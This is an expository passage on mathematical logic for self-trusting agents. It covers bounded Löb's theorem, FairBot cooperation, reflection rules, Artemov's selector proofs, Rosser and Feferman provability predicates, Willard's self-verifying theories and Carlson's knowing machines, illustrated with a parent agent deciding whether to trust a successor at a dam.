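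That calculation would be impractical because the number of strings grows exponentially with n, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out. Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs for a wide class of theories, with length at most polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. These proofs are shorter because they use partial truth predicates. A proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n, so one such predicate covers every line, and we can show that all the lines are true without checking every string. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports that for some theories with finitely many axioms, the length grows only in proportion to n, given suitable rules of proof.

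Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also showed that the proofs can't be too short. Their length is at least n^ε, where ε is some fixed positive number. The argument adapts Gödel's, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Let δ(m) be a sentence equivalent to "δ(m) has no proof of m symbols or fewer".
2. If δ(m) did have such a proof, T could check it and would also prove that δ(m) is false. This would give a proof of 0 = 1 with at most about mᶜ symbols, for some fixed c.
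3. T can prove step 2 briefly, so a short proof of Con_T(mᶜ) would give a short proof of δ(m).
4. If T is consistent, δ(m) has no proof of m symbols or fewer. So the proof of Con_T(mᶜ) must have roughly m symbols or more.

With n = mᶜ, this lower bound is about n^(1/c). The statement Con_T(n) is far shorter than that, because writing n takes only about log n symbols. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from this gap. If T proved Con_T(n) for all n at once, substituting a particular n into that proof would add only about log n symbols. For large n, the resulting proof of Con_T(n) would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

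The same methods give reflection for proofs of limited length, "if φ has a proof of n symbols or fewer, then φ". When φ is 0 = 1, this is Con_T(n), so proofs of reflection can't in general be shorter than proofs of Con_T(n). A parent could therefore approve a successor that ignores any proof longer than a million symbols. This might take the parent longer than checking one such proof, but it would only have to be done once, and the result would cover every proof the successor found. If the proof of reflection is longer than n symbols, however, each agent in a chain needs a higher length limit than the agent it builds, so the limit falls with every generation.

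An agent whose axioms are weaker than its successor's seems to be in a worse position. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a woman who accepts a system weaker than PA and has such doubts about infinity that she cares only whether PA has a contradiction short enough for someone to find. Pudlák and others conjecture that, in such a system, proofs of Con_PA(n), the statement that PA has no contradiction of length n or less, grow faster than any polynomial in n. If they are right, any proof we could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, and she might reasonably keep looking for longer ones.

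### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but real programs have limited memory. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that the obstacle remains even for an agent that searches only for proofs up to some limit.

Write □_k φ for "φ has a proof of k characters or fewer", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "the successor with length limit k keeps the water low". Critch's theorem has these parts:

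- T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of f(k) characters or fewer, then p(k).
- The limit f(k) is computable and grows fast enough. Let E(m) bound the length of a proof that some proof of m characters exists. Then f(k) must eventually outgrow E applied to any multiple of log k. Critch expects E(m) to be roughly proportional to m in a well-designed prover, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.
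- It follows that T proves p(k) for every k above some number.

The proof follows Löb's, with a count of the characters.

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but stays well below f(k). The diagonal lemma, in a version that allows a variable, gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of g(k) characters or fewer, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. Then T proves in about E(g(k)) characters that it does. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of p(k), and for large k its length is less than f(k).
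3. By the assumption about p, it follows that p(k) holds. Steps 2 and 3 have shown that if ψ(k) has a proof within the limit g(k), then p(k). But that is ψ(k), so T has proved ψ(k) for all large k, in a single proof of fixed length.
4. Putting a particular k into this proof adds only about log k characters. For large k, the result fits within g(k).
5. So ψ(k) has a proof within the limit, and p(k) holds.

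The theorem allows an agent to prove bounded reflection for each limit separately. The agent can't prove it for all limits with a single argument unless it can already prove p(k) for all large k without considering any successor's proofs. The bounds on Con_T(n) imply that the separate proofs must get longer as the limit increases.

Critch uses the theorem to get agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, up to a length limit k, that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

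FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when its proof-length limit is large enough. Each program seems to be waiting for the other, so we might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them got it right with a valid argument at first. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". From the code, T proves that if p(k) has a proof of k characters or fewer, then p(k) holds. By Critch's theorem, p(k) therefore holds for all large k. He extends this to programs with different code, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

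*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes this as a solution to the Löbian obstacle that makes use of Löb's theorem. It works because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that it will cooperate, which makes the reflection step true. At the dam, finding a proof that it is safe to close gate 3 has no effect on whether it is safe, so an agent there needs another reason to think that provable claims about gates are true.

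### A rule in place of an axiom

A weaker proposal is to add a rule of inference that lets us infer φ once T has proved □_T⌜φ⌝. Logicians call it the reflection rule, or Parikh's rule, after Rohit Parikh, who studied it in 1971.

The rule adds no theorems if T is 1-consistent. Such a theory proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with a certain checkable property", and □_T⌜φ⌝ has that form. So if T proves □_T⌜φ⌝, then T already proves φ without the rule. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) notes that the rule can still make proofs much shorter, and logicians call provability with the rule "fast provability". Solovay's theory is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is provable in it, so adding the rule would make it inconsistent.

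T can't prove that the rule is harmless. If it could, it would prove □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), which says that if 0 = 1 is provably provable, then it is provable. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □(0 = 1), its own inconsistency. Gadsby describes a similar gap for single proofs. If T is 1-consistent, then for each number n it proves "if n codes a proof that φ is provable, then φ". But T can't prove that it proves all of these conditionals, although it can prove this for the corresponding conditionals about ordinary proofs of φ.

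Even where it is safe, the rule doesn't give an agent reflection. To prove □φ → φ we would normally assume □φ and derive φ, but the rule applies only to theorems, not to assumptions. The parent at the dam can't use it, because it hasn't proved that any particular φ(b) is provable. It is reasoning about what follows if the successor finds a proof. Adding the rule also gives a new notion of provability, which satisfies the derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem applies to it too.

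The rule does help with the machine next to the dam. If the agent has established as a fact that the machine printed "if you close gate 3, then G", and so that the sentence is provable, it may infer the sentence and close the gate without seeing the proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected a more generous rule for acting, on which a proof of □A permits whatever a proof of A would. That rule would also let the agent close the gate, but Weaver gives a case in which it fails. Suppose an agent proves "A or □A". It may act if A is true or if A is provable, but the rule doesn't let it act because it has proved neither A nor □A.

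PA proves "either PA is consistent, or PA proves that it is consistent", because an inconsistent theory proves everything. But if PA is sound, it proves neither half separately.

Weaver thinks a rule that infers A from □A is safer than the implication □A → A. By provability he means having a perfect justification, an informal sense, but his reason applies to formal provability too. Accepting the implication means accepting all proofs at once, including those that use the implication itself, which is circular. With the rule, someone who accepts the proofs that never use it can go on to accept those that use it once, then twice, and so on.

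### Artemov's proof of consistency

Sergei Artemov first claimed in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA proves its own consistency. He agrees that PA doesn't prove the formula Con(PA), but he identifies consistency with a series of separate statements, "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and so on. He traces this reading to Hilbert.

Proving a series can't just mean proving each member, because then nobody would have shown within PA that the proofs exist. Artemov requires two things, which together he calls a selector proof:

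- a selector, which is a computable function s that takes n and returns a proof in PA of the nth statement;
- a verifier, which is a proof in PA that s succeeds for every n.

He says mathematicians already work like this. They say that arithmetic proves the double negation law for every formula X, although no single sentence of arithmetic covers every case. They have a recipe for proving each instance and a reason why the recipe always works.

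To prove consistency, the selector uses partial truth predicates. Given a derivation D, it finds a Tr_n that covers every line of D. It then builds a proof that every line satisfies Tr_n and 0 = 1 doesn't, so 0 = 1 isn't a line of D. PA can verify the whole procedure. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule this out, because PA never proves the single formula stating that no derivation contains 0 = 1.

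The idea comes from Artemov's Logic of Proofs, which replaces the □φ of ordinary provability logic with t:φ, where t names a particular proof. The Logic of Proofs contains the reflection principle t:φ → φ. PA proves every instance of this principle by the two-case argument for a single number, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) obtains selector proofs from the same translation. The claim "it is provable that, for every x, F(x) is provable" contains two implicit "there is a proof" quantifiers, and replacing them with named proofs gives the verifier v and the selector s(x).

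The most serious objection is that the result is trivial, and a theorem of Gadsby's makes this precise, though he takes no side in the dispute. Let F(x) be a property that a machine can check. Then T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when T proves

Con(T) → ∀x F(x).

If F(x) is "x does not code a contradiction in W", then T selector-proves the consistency of W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). In Artemov's result, W is T, so the condition is Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves. A selector for this case can be defined without truth predicates. If x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector returns the calculation that shows this. If x does, it derives F(x) from the contradiction. PA can verify that this always works.

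Artemov himself rejects this selector as a trick. On his account, a consistency proof needs an informal mathematical argument that each derivation is free of contradiction, and its formal version in PA only shows that the argument used nothing beyond PA. This selector doesn't come from such an argument. He adds that his opponents also depend on informal judgement. PA proves some formulas, due to J. Barkley Rosser, that look like consistency statements, but logicians dismiss them because they don't express consistency properly.

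His point about Rosser is fair, but the two selectors are more alike than he suggests. In the 2024 construction, the selector proves that the lines of D are true by first proving those lines, and D already contains the proofs. If D ended in 0 = 1, the selector would use that contradiction and still return a formally valid proof that D contains no contradiction. That leaves the informal argument, which persuades someone who already trusts the axioms. It does show that such a person can deal with each derivation without going beyond PA.

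The notion of a selector proof isn't trivial, because PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) gives a related contrast for proofs of limited length. A weak theory can verify a sequence of proofs in T, one for each Con_T(n). But even T plus Con(T) can't verify any sequence of proofs in T of the corresponding statements about T plus Con(T). PA also has a selector proof that every Goodstein sequence ends, a fact about numbers that it can't prove as one general statement.

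Gadsby also explains that the cases differ in whether all the proofs a selector returns use axioms from one finite part of PA. If they do, PA can prove the general statement by applying its reflection principle for that part. For consistency they never do, because more complex derivations need truth predicates of higher complexity, which require more of the induction axioms.

### Accepting each case but not all of them

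Weaver asks what a machine should do when it has proved "for every n, A(n) is provable" but may act only if A(n) holds for every n. The machine still can't assert all the cases, even though it has proved that each is provable. This is odder than a machine that can prove each case but hasn't noticed a pattern. Weaver's earlier *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* makes a similar complaint about accounts of how far a certain kind of mathematician can go. On those accounts, the mathematician sees that he would accept each statement in a set, but he can't go on to accept the whole set. Weaver finds it hard to imagine plausible beliefs that would stop the mathematician from doing so.

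An agent with Artemov's proof is this kind of reasoner. It has proved that its selector yields a proof for every derivation, but it must not conclude that no derivation contains a contradiction. Artemov considers this restraint a virtue because selector proofs add no theorems to PA and so require no new trust. He says they remove the need for a tower of theories in which each verifies the one below, and that no logical barrier prevents formal systems from verifying "their actual derivations".

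This is right for derivations that already exist, but the parent at the dam has to decide before its successor has derived anything, so it needs a premise about all the successor's possible proofs. The single formula Con(PA) would help. If G is a Π1 sentence, such as "the water stays low on every future day" in a dam that runs by fixed, computable laws, then Con(PA) is enough to get from "G is provable" to G. The parent can't make that step using the series of separate statements, because it would have to know which number codes the successor's proof.

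Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing PA lets an agent take the last step in general and infer "for every n, A(n)" from "for every n, A(n) is provable". Such a theory can prove that every case of its own consistency statement is provable, so with this step it would prove its own consistency. Adding the step to PA for proofs in PA is safe, but the result is a stronger theory, and an agent that uses it cannot take the step for its own proofs.

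The agent could also keep its theory but change its rule for acting, so that when it proves that every case of a general statement is provable, it may act as if it had proved the statement itself. Weaver thinks it reasonable to expect this much. But when the agent considers a successor with the same rule, it knows only that the successor will have proved that every case is provable. To conclude that the cases are true, the agent has to trust a proof it hasn't seen.

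## Dropping an assumption that the impossibility proofs use

Löb's theorem depends on all three derivability conditions, and the simple form of Montague's argument depends on only one of them, necessitation. Both also depend on the diagonal lemma and on a theory that can do some arithmetic. An agent that gave up one of these assumptions might be able to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Logicians have tried changing the provability predicate, weakening the arithmetic, and describing knowledge in a language that cannot express self-reference.

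### Rosser's predicate

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser changed the definition of provability in order to improve Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A sentence φ is Rosser-provable in T, written □ᴿφ here, if

some number p codes a proof of φ from T, and no number up to p codes a proof of ¬φ.

If T is consistent, the extra clause makes no difference, because a provable sentence then has no refutation at all. As *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes, the Rosser-provable sentences of a consistent theory are exactly its theorems. But T can now prove that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable:

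1. T proves 0 ≠ 1. Let q be the code of such a proof.
2. If 0 = 1 is Rosser-provable, its proof has a code below q, since otherwise the proof of 0 ≠ 1 would come first.
3. Only finitely many numbers lie below q. T is consistent, so none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1, and T can confirm this by calculation.

Even Robinson arithmetic can do this. The result looks like a consistency statement, but its proof in T checks only the numbers below q. That proof doesn't rule out a larger number that codes a proof of 0 = 1.

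The same calculation works for any sentence φ that T refutes. T proves that φ is not Rosser-provable, and so it proves □ᴿφ → φ. With Rosser's predicate, T therefore proves reflection for every sentence that it proves or refutes, whereas with the ordinary predicate, Löb's theorem limits this to the sentences that T proves.

If T is consistent, it doesn't prove the reflection principle □ᴿφ → φ for every sentence φ, because Rosser's predicate □ᴿ satisfies necessitation. When T proves φ, it also proves □ᴿφ, since it can check the proof and check that no smaller number codes a refutation. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ρ equivalent to ¬□ᴿρ, and Montague's argument then shows that T would be inconsistent if it proved □ᴿρ → ρ.

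*Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) shows that no Rosser predicate satisfies both of the other two derivability conditions, distribution over implication and provability of provability. We would expect distribution to be the one that fails. Suppose φ → ψ and φ each have a proof that comes before any refutation. Joining these proofs gives a longer proof of ψ, and T can't rule out that a refutation of ψ comes before it.

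Suppose the parent at the dam has proved that the wall can't hold 40 metres of water. It can then prove that a successor which applies Rosser's test will never accept "the wall can hold 40 metres". But the parent had already settled that question, and the result gives it no reason to trust the successor on claims that the parent has neither proved nor refuted. The test is also infeasible in practice, because the successor would have to search every smaller number for a refutation.

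The agent's designers could instead add □ᴿφ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2023) reports Goryachev's theorem that the enlarged theory is equivalent to T with ordinary local reflection exactly when the enlarged theory proves Con(T). This is because Con(T) lets us prove that Rosser and ordinary provability coincide.

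Whether the enlarged theory proves Con(T) depends on which Rosser predicate we choose. Listing the proofs of T in a different order can give a different predicate, because it changes which proofs come before which refutations. An agent's confidence in its own consistency shouldn't depend on that order. Kurahashi had earlier found some Rosser predicates for which the enlarged theory proves Con(T) and others for which it doesn't. Kogure and Kurahashi add that, for any limit on the complexity of sentences, there is a Rosser predicate for which full reflection yields Con(T) but reflection for sentences within the limit does not. With the ordinary provability predicate, the single instance of reflection for 0 = 1 is enough to prove Con(T).

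### Feferman's predicate

Solomon Feferman kept the usual definition of a proof and changed the formula that picks out the axioms. In the case of PA, a number x passes his test if

x codes an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA with codes up to x are consistent with each other.

If PA is consistent, every axiom passes, so the axioms that pass are just the axioms of PA. □ᶠφ means "φ has a proof from axioms that pass". PA proves ¬□ᶠ(0 = 1) in a few lines. A proof of 0 = 1 from axioms that pass would use only finitely many of them. The one with the largest code passes only if all the axioms up to and including it are consistent together, but the proof derives a contradiction from them.

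Necessitation still holds. PA proves the soundness of every finite part of itself, so for each particular axiom it can prove that the axioms up to it are consistent. Distribution also holds, since we can join two proofs as before. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), provability of provability fails. An axiom passes the test if no number codes a contradiction from the axioms up to it, and PA can't show in general that if such a claim is true, it is provable.

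Löb's proof therefore stops at the line □D → □□D. Montague's argument doesn't use that line, so PA can't prove □ᶠφ → φ for every φ unless PA is inconsistent. PA does again prove □ᶠφ → φ for each φ that it refutes. If PA proves ¬φ, then it proves □ᶠ¬φ, and together with □ᶠφ this would make 0 = 1 provable in Feferman's sense. PA proves that this is impossible, so it proves ¬□ᶠφ, which implies □ᶠφ → φ.

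The predicate is also poorly suited to a successor that is a program. A program can check whether a line of a proof is on the list of axioms, but it can't confirm by a search that a set of axioms is consistent, because the search would never end. So the parent learns from the successor's code that the successor acts on ordinary proofs. To use Feferman's predicate, the parent would need the premise that every provable sentence is also provable in Feferman's sense. PA can't prove this premise, because PA proves that 0 = 1 isn't provable in Feferman's sense, and with the premise it would also prove Con(PA).

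According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, whether Gödel's second theorem holds depends on the formula that defines the axioms. It holds if a finite search can confirm that something satisfies the formula, and it fails for some formulas of the form "for every n", such as Feferman's. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) reports that Feferman also found a general way to alter a provability predicate so that its consistency statement becomes strictly weaker or strictly stronger. A predicate can therefore pick out the right set of theorems and still not mean what we want it to mean.

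### Arithmetic that might have a largest number

Instead of changing the predicate, we could add an axiom of this kind to a theory:

There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one.

The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write an axiom asserting the consistency of the theory that contains it. Adding it to PA produces a contradiction, because the resulting theory contains PA and proves its own consistency. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, found weaker theories to which it can be added without contradiction.

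An operation is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that it gives a result for all inputs. Addition and multiplication are provably total in PA. Willard replaces them with subtraction, division and a few other operations whose results are never larger than their largest input. His theories can still express x + y = z as z − x = y with a condition on the sizes. They have a name for every ordinary number, so they can prove any particular sum, such as 2 + 3 = 5. But they may be unable to prove that every pair of numbers has a sum, or even that every number has a next one.

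The theories are otherwise quite strong. Let A be PA or a suitable consistent extension of it. For every Π1 sentence Φ, Willard adds the axiom "if A proves Φ, then Φ", with Φ rewritten in terms of the new operations. His theory then proves all of A's Π1 theorems in this rewritten form.

How much self-trust he can add depends on the operations and on the notion of proof. The proofs described so far, called Hilbert proofs, let us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ by modus ponens. A semantic tableau proof has no such rule. To prove φ, we start from ¬φ and break it and the axioms into simpler sentences, splitting into branches whenever we reach an "or". The proof is complete when every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableau proofs can be much longer, because we can't prove a lemma once and then reuse it.

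*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011) sorts theories by which operations they treat as total. The table gives the best result for each kind.

| Operations that are total by axiom | Proofs whose consistency some natural theory of this kind verifies |
|---|---|
| Next number, addition, multiplication | Neither tableau nor Hilbert proofs |
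| Next number, addition | Tableau proofs |
| None of these | Hilbert proofs |

This approach has tight limits. Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent theory extending Robinson arithmetic can prove its own consistency for Hilbert proofs. Robert Solovay extended this to theories that prove only that every number has a successor, provided they have the usual laws of addition and multiplication.

Willard's system for Hilbert proofs, ISREF(A), goes further than consistency. It has the following axiom for every sentence Ψ:

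For every x above 0, if a proof of Ψ in this system names only numbers below x, then Ψ is true when its quantifiers range over the numbers below x.

His argument that the system is consistent is short:

1. Suppose ISREF(A) is inconsistent. Its other axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, so one of the reflection axioms must be false. There is then a sentence Ψ and a number x such that Ψ has a proof naming only numbers below x, but Ψ is false over the numbers below x. Choose an example with the smallest possible x.
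2. Consider the structure that contains only the numbers below x. Subtraction and division make sense there, because they never lead to a larger number. The system's other axioms remain true, because a true "for every" claim can't become false when there are fewer numbers to check.
3. Ψ is false in this structure, so at least one axiom in its proof is false there. By step 2, it must be a reflection axiom.
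4. If a reflection axiom is false there, some number smaller than x gives another example of the kind described in step 1. But x was the smallest.

Adding the axiom "every number has a next one" would break step 2, since the axiom is false in a finite structure. No other proof could avoid this problem, because by Solovay's theorem, ISREF(A) becomes inconsistent with that axiom added, even if we first replace all its reflection axioms with just the claim that the system doesn't prove 0 = 1.

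The system uses its reflection axioms to prove what Willard calls the Tangibility Reflection Principle. Under this principle, if Ψ is provable, then for any tangible x, Ψ holds when each "for every" in it is limited to the numbers up to x. In ISREF(A), x is tangible if some number is at least two larger. Every ordinary number is tangible, and the system can prove this for each one separately, but it can't prove that all numbers are tangible because it can't rule out a largest number.

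If Ψ has no unlimited "for every", the restriction has no effect and the system proves □Ψ → Ψ. This covers 0 = 1 and sentences of the form "there is a number with a certain checkable property". For "the water stays low on every future day", the guarantee is weaker but still useful. For any given day, such as the millionth, the agent can prove that if its successor proves this sentence, the water will stay low up to that day. Unlike the methods that stay within PA, this approach lets the successor use the same axioms as its parent and proofs of any length, without trust weakening from one generation to the next.

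In exchange, the agent must give up some very ordinary beliefs. If it numbers the days, it can't accept that every day is followed by another, or its theory becomes inconsistent. Reasoning about programs causes similar trouble, because the record of a computation gets longer with each step and the theory can't prove that the longer record always exists. Willard calls the systems awkward, but they interest him because people seem to presume that their own thinking is consistent, and he wants to know how much of that presumption a formal theory can include.

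The agent's self-trust is also assumed, as an axiom. The reason to think this axiom is harmless is Willard's consistency proof, which assumes that A is consistent and uses reasoning that ISREF(A) can't carry out. Full reflection is still impossible. Willard proves that a consistent theory of this kind that includes all of PA's Π1 theorems about subtraction and division can't prove □Ψ → Ψ for every Π1 sentence Ψ, whether or not it proves that every number has a successor.

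A theory that keeps multiplication can sometimes prove its own consistency for proofs whose codes lie in a definable cut. A cut is a collection of numbers that provably contains 0, contains y + 1 whenever it contains y, and contains every number below each of its members. A theory with full induction can prove that the cut contains every number, but a weaker theory may not be able to. Willard reports Pudlák's result that nearly every theory with finitely many axioms can prove, for some cut, that the cut contains no tableau proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms. No consistent extension of Robinson arithmetic can do this for Hilbert proofs. The theory can prove that any particular number is in the cut, but the parent at the dam doesn't know which number will encode its successor's proof.

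Some other kinds of theory also verify themselves. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) gives an example whose consistency statement is a natural one, written in the language of arithmetic and translated into sets in a fixed way.

### A machine that doesn't know which machine it is

Philosophers debating whether the mind is a machine have long known of a related limit. An idealised machine that knows only truths, can do arithmetic and can reflect on itself can't know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. William Reinhardt conjectured that it could know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) explains the result and extends it to machines that know things about one another.

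Carlson's language is that of arithmetic with an extra symbol K. If φ is a formula, then so is Kφ, "the machine knows φ". The main axioms are:

- Kφ → φ.
- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- Kφ → KKφ.
- Kφ, for every φ that is true by logic alone.
- The axioms of PA, with induction for formulas that contain K.
- For every formula φ(x), there is a program e that lists exactly the numbers x for which Kφ(x).
- Kφ, for every φ that is itself one of the axioms.

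The machine knows a sentence exactly when the sentence follows from these axioms, and Carlson's theorem implies that the axioms are true under this reading of "know". The formulas may contain variables, so the first axiom includes "for every b, if I know φ(b), then φ(b)". This is uniform reflection for the machine's own knowledge, and the machine knows it.

Montague's argument doesn't refute this, because K is an operator, not a predicate. A predicate applies to numbers, so we can write "x is the code of something the machine knows" and put any number in place of x. The diagonal lemma needs such a formula. An operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. We can write ¬Kφ once we have φ, but K has no variable that we could replace with the sentence's own code, so the lemma doesn't give us a sentence equivalent to "I don't know this sentence".

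The missing sentence comes back if the machine learns its own code. Suppose program n lists exactly the sentences the machine knows, and the machine knows, for every φ, that if program n lists φ, then Kφ.

1. Since Kφ → φ, the machine can derive "if program n lists φ, then φ".
2. "Program n lists x" is an ordinary formula of arithmetic. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to "program n does not list D".
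3. If program n lists D, then D is true by step 1, and so program n does not list D. The machine concludes that program n doesn't list D, and therefore that D is true.
4. The machine has now derived D, so program n does list D. The machine has derived a falsehood.

This is a serious problem for the parent at the dam. By reading the successor's code, it learns that the successor acts on whatever program n lists. The parent's reflection axioms let it trust its own knowledge, K, but to apply them to the successor, it would have to know that it knows everything program n lists. If the successor is an exact copy, this is true, but the argument above shows that a truthful machine can't know it. The parent has the same difficulty with a theorem-printing machine next to the dam. The programmers can't help by telling the parent its own code, because a machine that learned its code this way would no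 longer be truthful.

Carlson's proof has to avoid circular reasoning. To show that the axioms are true, we must show that Kφ → φ is true, which means showing that everything that follows from the axioms is true. His method, as Alexander presents it, labels each K with a stage α, which is an ordinal. The ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. Kᵅφ means that φ follows from the axioms that mention only stages below α, so we can prove the labelled axioms true one stage at a time. Any proof mentions only finitely many stages, and by a fact about ordinals, we can often replace these with earlier stages and still have a valid proof. At certain stages, Kᵅ therefore covers the same sentences as knowledge with no limit on the stage, and we can erase the labels.

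Alexander considers an infinite family of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each with an operator for what each of the others proves. He orders them so that no sequence of ever-lower theories goes on forever. He then constructs two kinds of family in which every theory is true.

| | Family that knows every code | Family that trusts itself |
|---|---|---|
| A theory has axioms giving the exact code of | Every theory, including itself | The theories below it |
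| A theory has axioms stating the truth of | The theories below it | Itself and the theories below it |
| A theory has axioms stating that some code exists for | Every theory, as a consequence of the exact codes | Every theory |

No theory in either kind of family has axioms that state both its own code and its own truth. In the family whose axioms give every theory's code, each theory states its own code but only the truth of the theories below it. To construct this family, we define, for each number n, theories whose axioms include "program n lists exactly what these theories prove". A computer can turn n into a program that lists what they really prove. By Kleene's recursion theorem, this program and program n give the same list for some n, so for that n the axioms about codes are true. We show that the axioms about truth are true by induction, starting from the lowest theories. When we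 reach Tᵢ, we already know that the theories below it are true, so Tᵢ's axioms stating their truth are true. If Tᵢ also had an axiom stating its own truth, the induction would assume what it was trying to prove.

An agent reasoning in one of these theories can approve a successor that reasons in a lower one, because it knows the lower theory's code and knows that the theory is true. This fills the gap in the parent's argument, but each successor has to be lower than the one before, and the order allows only finitely many steps down. Alexander also proves that both results hold for some orders with endless descent, though his proof doesn't give an example. He shows that if no such order existed, arithmetic with a truth predicate could define which orders have no endless descent, which is too complicated for it to define. If the theories can also express statements about computable ordinals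 and include some basic facts about them, the results no longer extend to orders with endless descent.

### Giving up introspection

Positive introspection, the axiom Kφ → KKφ, corresponds to provability of provability. Dropping it should block Löb's proof for knowledge and belief in the same way that Feferman's predicate blocks it for provability.

Bolander points out that an agent uses introspection to notice what it doesn't know and needs to find out. In a game, an agent also has to think about an opponent who is thinking about that agent. But an agent can do much of this without the general principle that whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

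In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for any agent that can form self-referring sentences. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't. Together with Kφ → φ (whatever the agent knows is true) and the other rules, this implies positive introspection, meaning that an agent that knows φ knows that it does. If for every φ there is also a sentence ψ equivalent to "if I know ψ, then φ", all the conditions for Löb's theorem hold. Since Kφ → φ is an axiom, the agent then knows every sentence, including 0 = 1.

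KD45, the usual logic of belief, requires only that beliefs be consistent, not that they be true, but consistency is enough to cause the same problem. The agent never believes a contradiction, so "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem. By necessitation the agent believes this theorem, and by Löb's theorem it then believes 0 = 1. Ahrenbach finds similar failures in Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, which keeps positive but not negative introspection, and in Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic.

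These results depend on adding the self-referring sentences. These logics treat knowledge and belief as operators, as Carlson does, so arithmetic alone doesn't provide such sentences. Ahrenbach says that S5 can't describe an agent with expressive power beyond PA, and he makes the same objection to Hintikka's logic for humanlike agents. But Carlson's machine satisfies Hintikka's principles, knows all of PA and has consistent knowledge, so expressive power in arithmetic isn't what makes Hintikka's logic fail.

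He also argues that people can say things like "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and that game theorists already use self-reference when they define common knowledge. A fact φ is common knowledge when a sentence C holds that amounts to "φ, and everybody knows C". The common knowledge example doesn't support the stronger assumption. If everybody knew every truth, C could be φ itself and no contradiction would follow, whereas the sentence "I don't know this sentence" would be contradictory. The point about what people can say is better, and an agent that stores its knowledge as coded sentences will certainly meet such sentences.

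Ahrenbach proposes two logics that omit positive introspection. They differ in one axiom about belief.

| Principle | In symbols | Reasonable version | Supported version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge distributes over implication | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | Yes | Yes |
| What is known is true | Kφ → φ | Yes | Yes |
| Belief distributes over implication | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs are consistent | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Yes | Yes |
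| Knowledge entails belief | Kφ → Bφ | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable belief | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | Yes | No |
| Supported belief | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | Follows | Yes |
| Necessitation | From a proof of φ, infer Kφ | Yes | Yes |

Reasonable belief means that an agent that believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. Supported belief requires only that the agent doesn't know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger condition Bφ → BKφ, under which agents believe that they know everything they believe. He thinks this is overconfident, and it would also bring back positive introspection for belief.

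He shows that neither logic yields Löb's theorem, so he calls them Löb-safe. But both keep Kφ → φ and necessitation, which are enough for Montague's argument once the self-referring sentences are available. Let γ be equivalent to ¬Kγ. This is one of Ahrenbach's own sentences, "if I know γ, then φ", with a contradiction in place of φ. As before, the truth axiom gives ¬Kγ and hence γ, and necessitation then gives Kγ, which contradicts ¬Kγ.

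Both logics are therefore inconsistent for exactly the agents they were meant for. The argument doesn't use positive introspection, so giving it up doesn't help. To save the logic of knowledge, Ahrenbach would have to give up necessitation or the truth axiom, or exclude γ. He considers dropping the truth axiom in his discussion of the standard logics but decides against it, because nearly all philosophers hold that nobody can know a falsehood.

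The part of Ahrenbach's logics that concerns belief alone, however, is consistent if PA is. If Bφ is read as "φ is provable from PA in Feferman's sense", it satisfies distribution, consistency and necessitation, and the diagonal lemma supplies every self-referring sentence that he wants. An agent that follows these principles can believe that its beliefs are consistent, which an agent with positive introspection can't do without contradicting itself.

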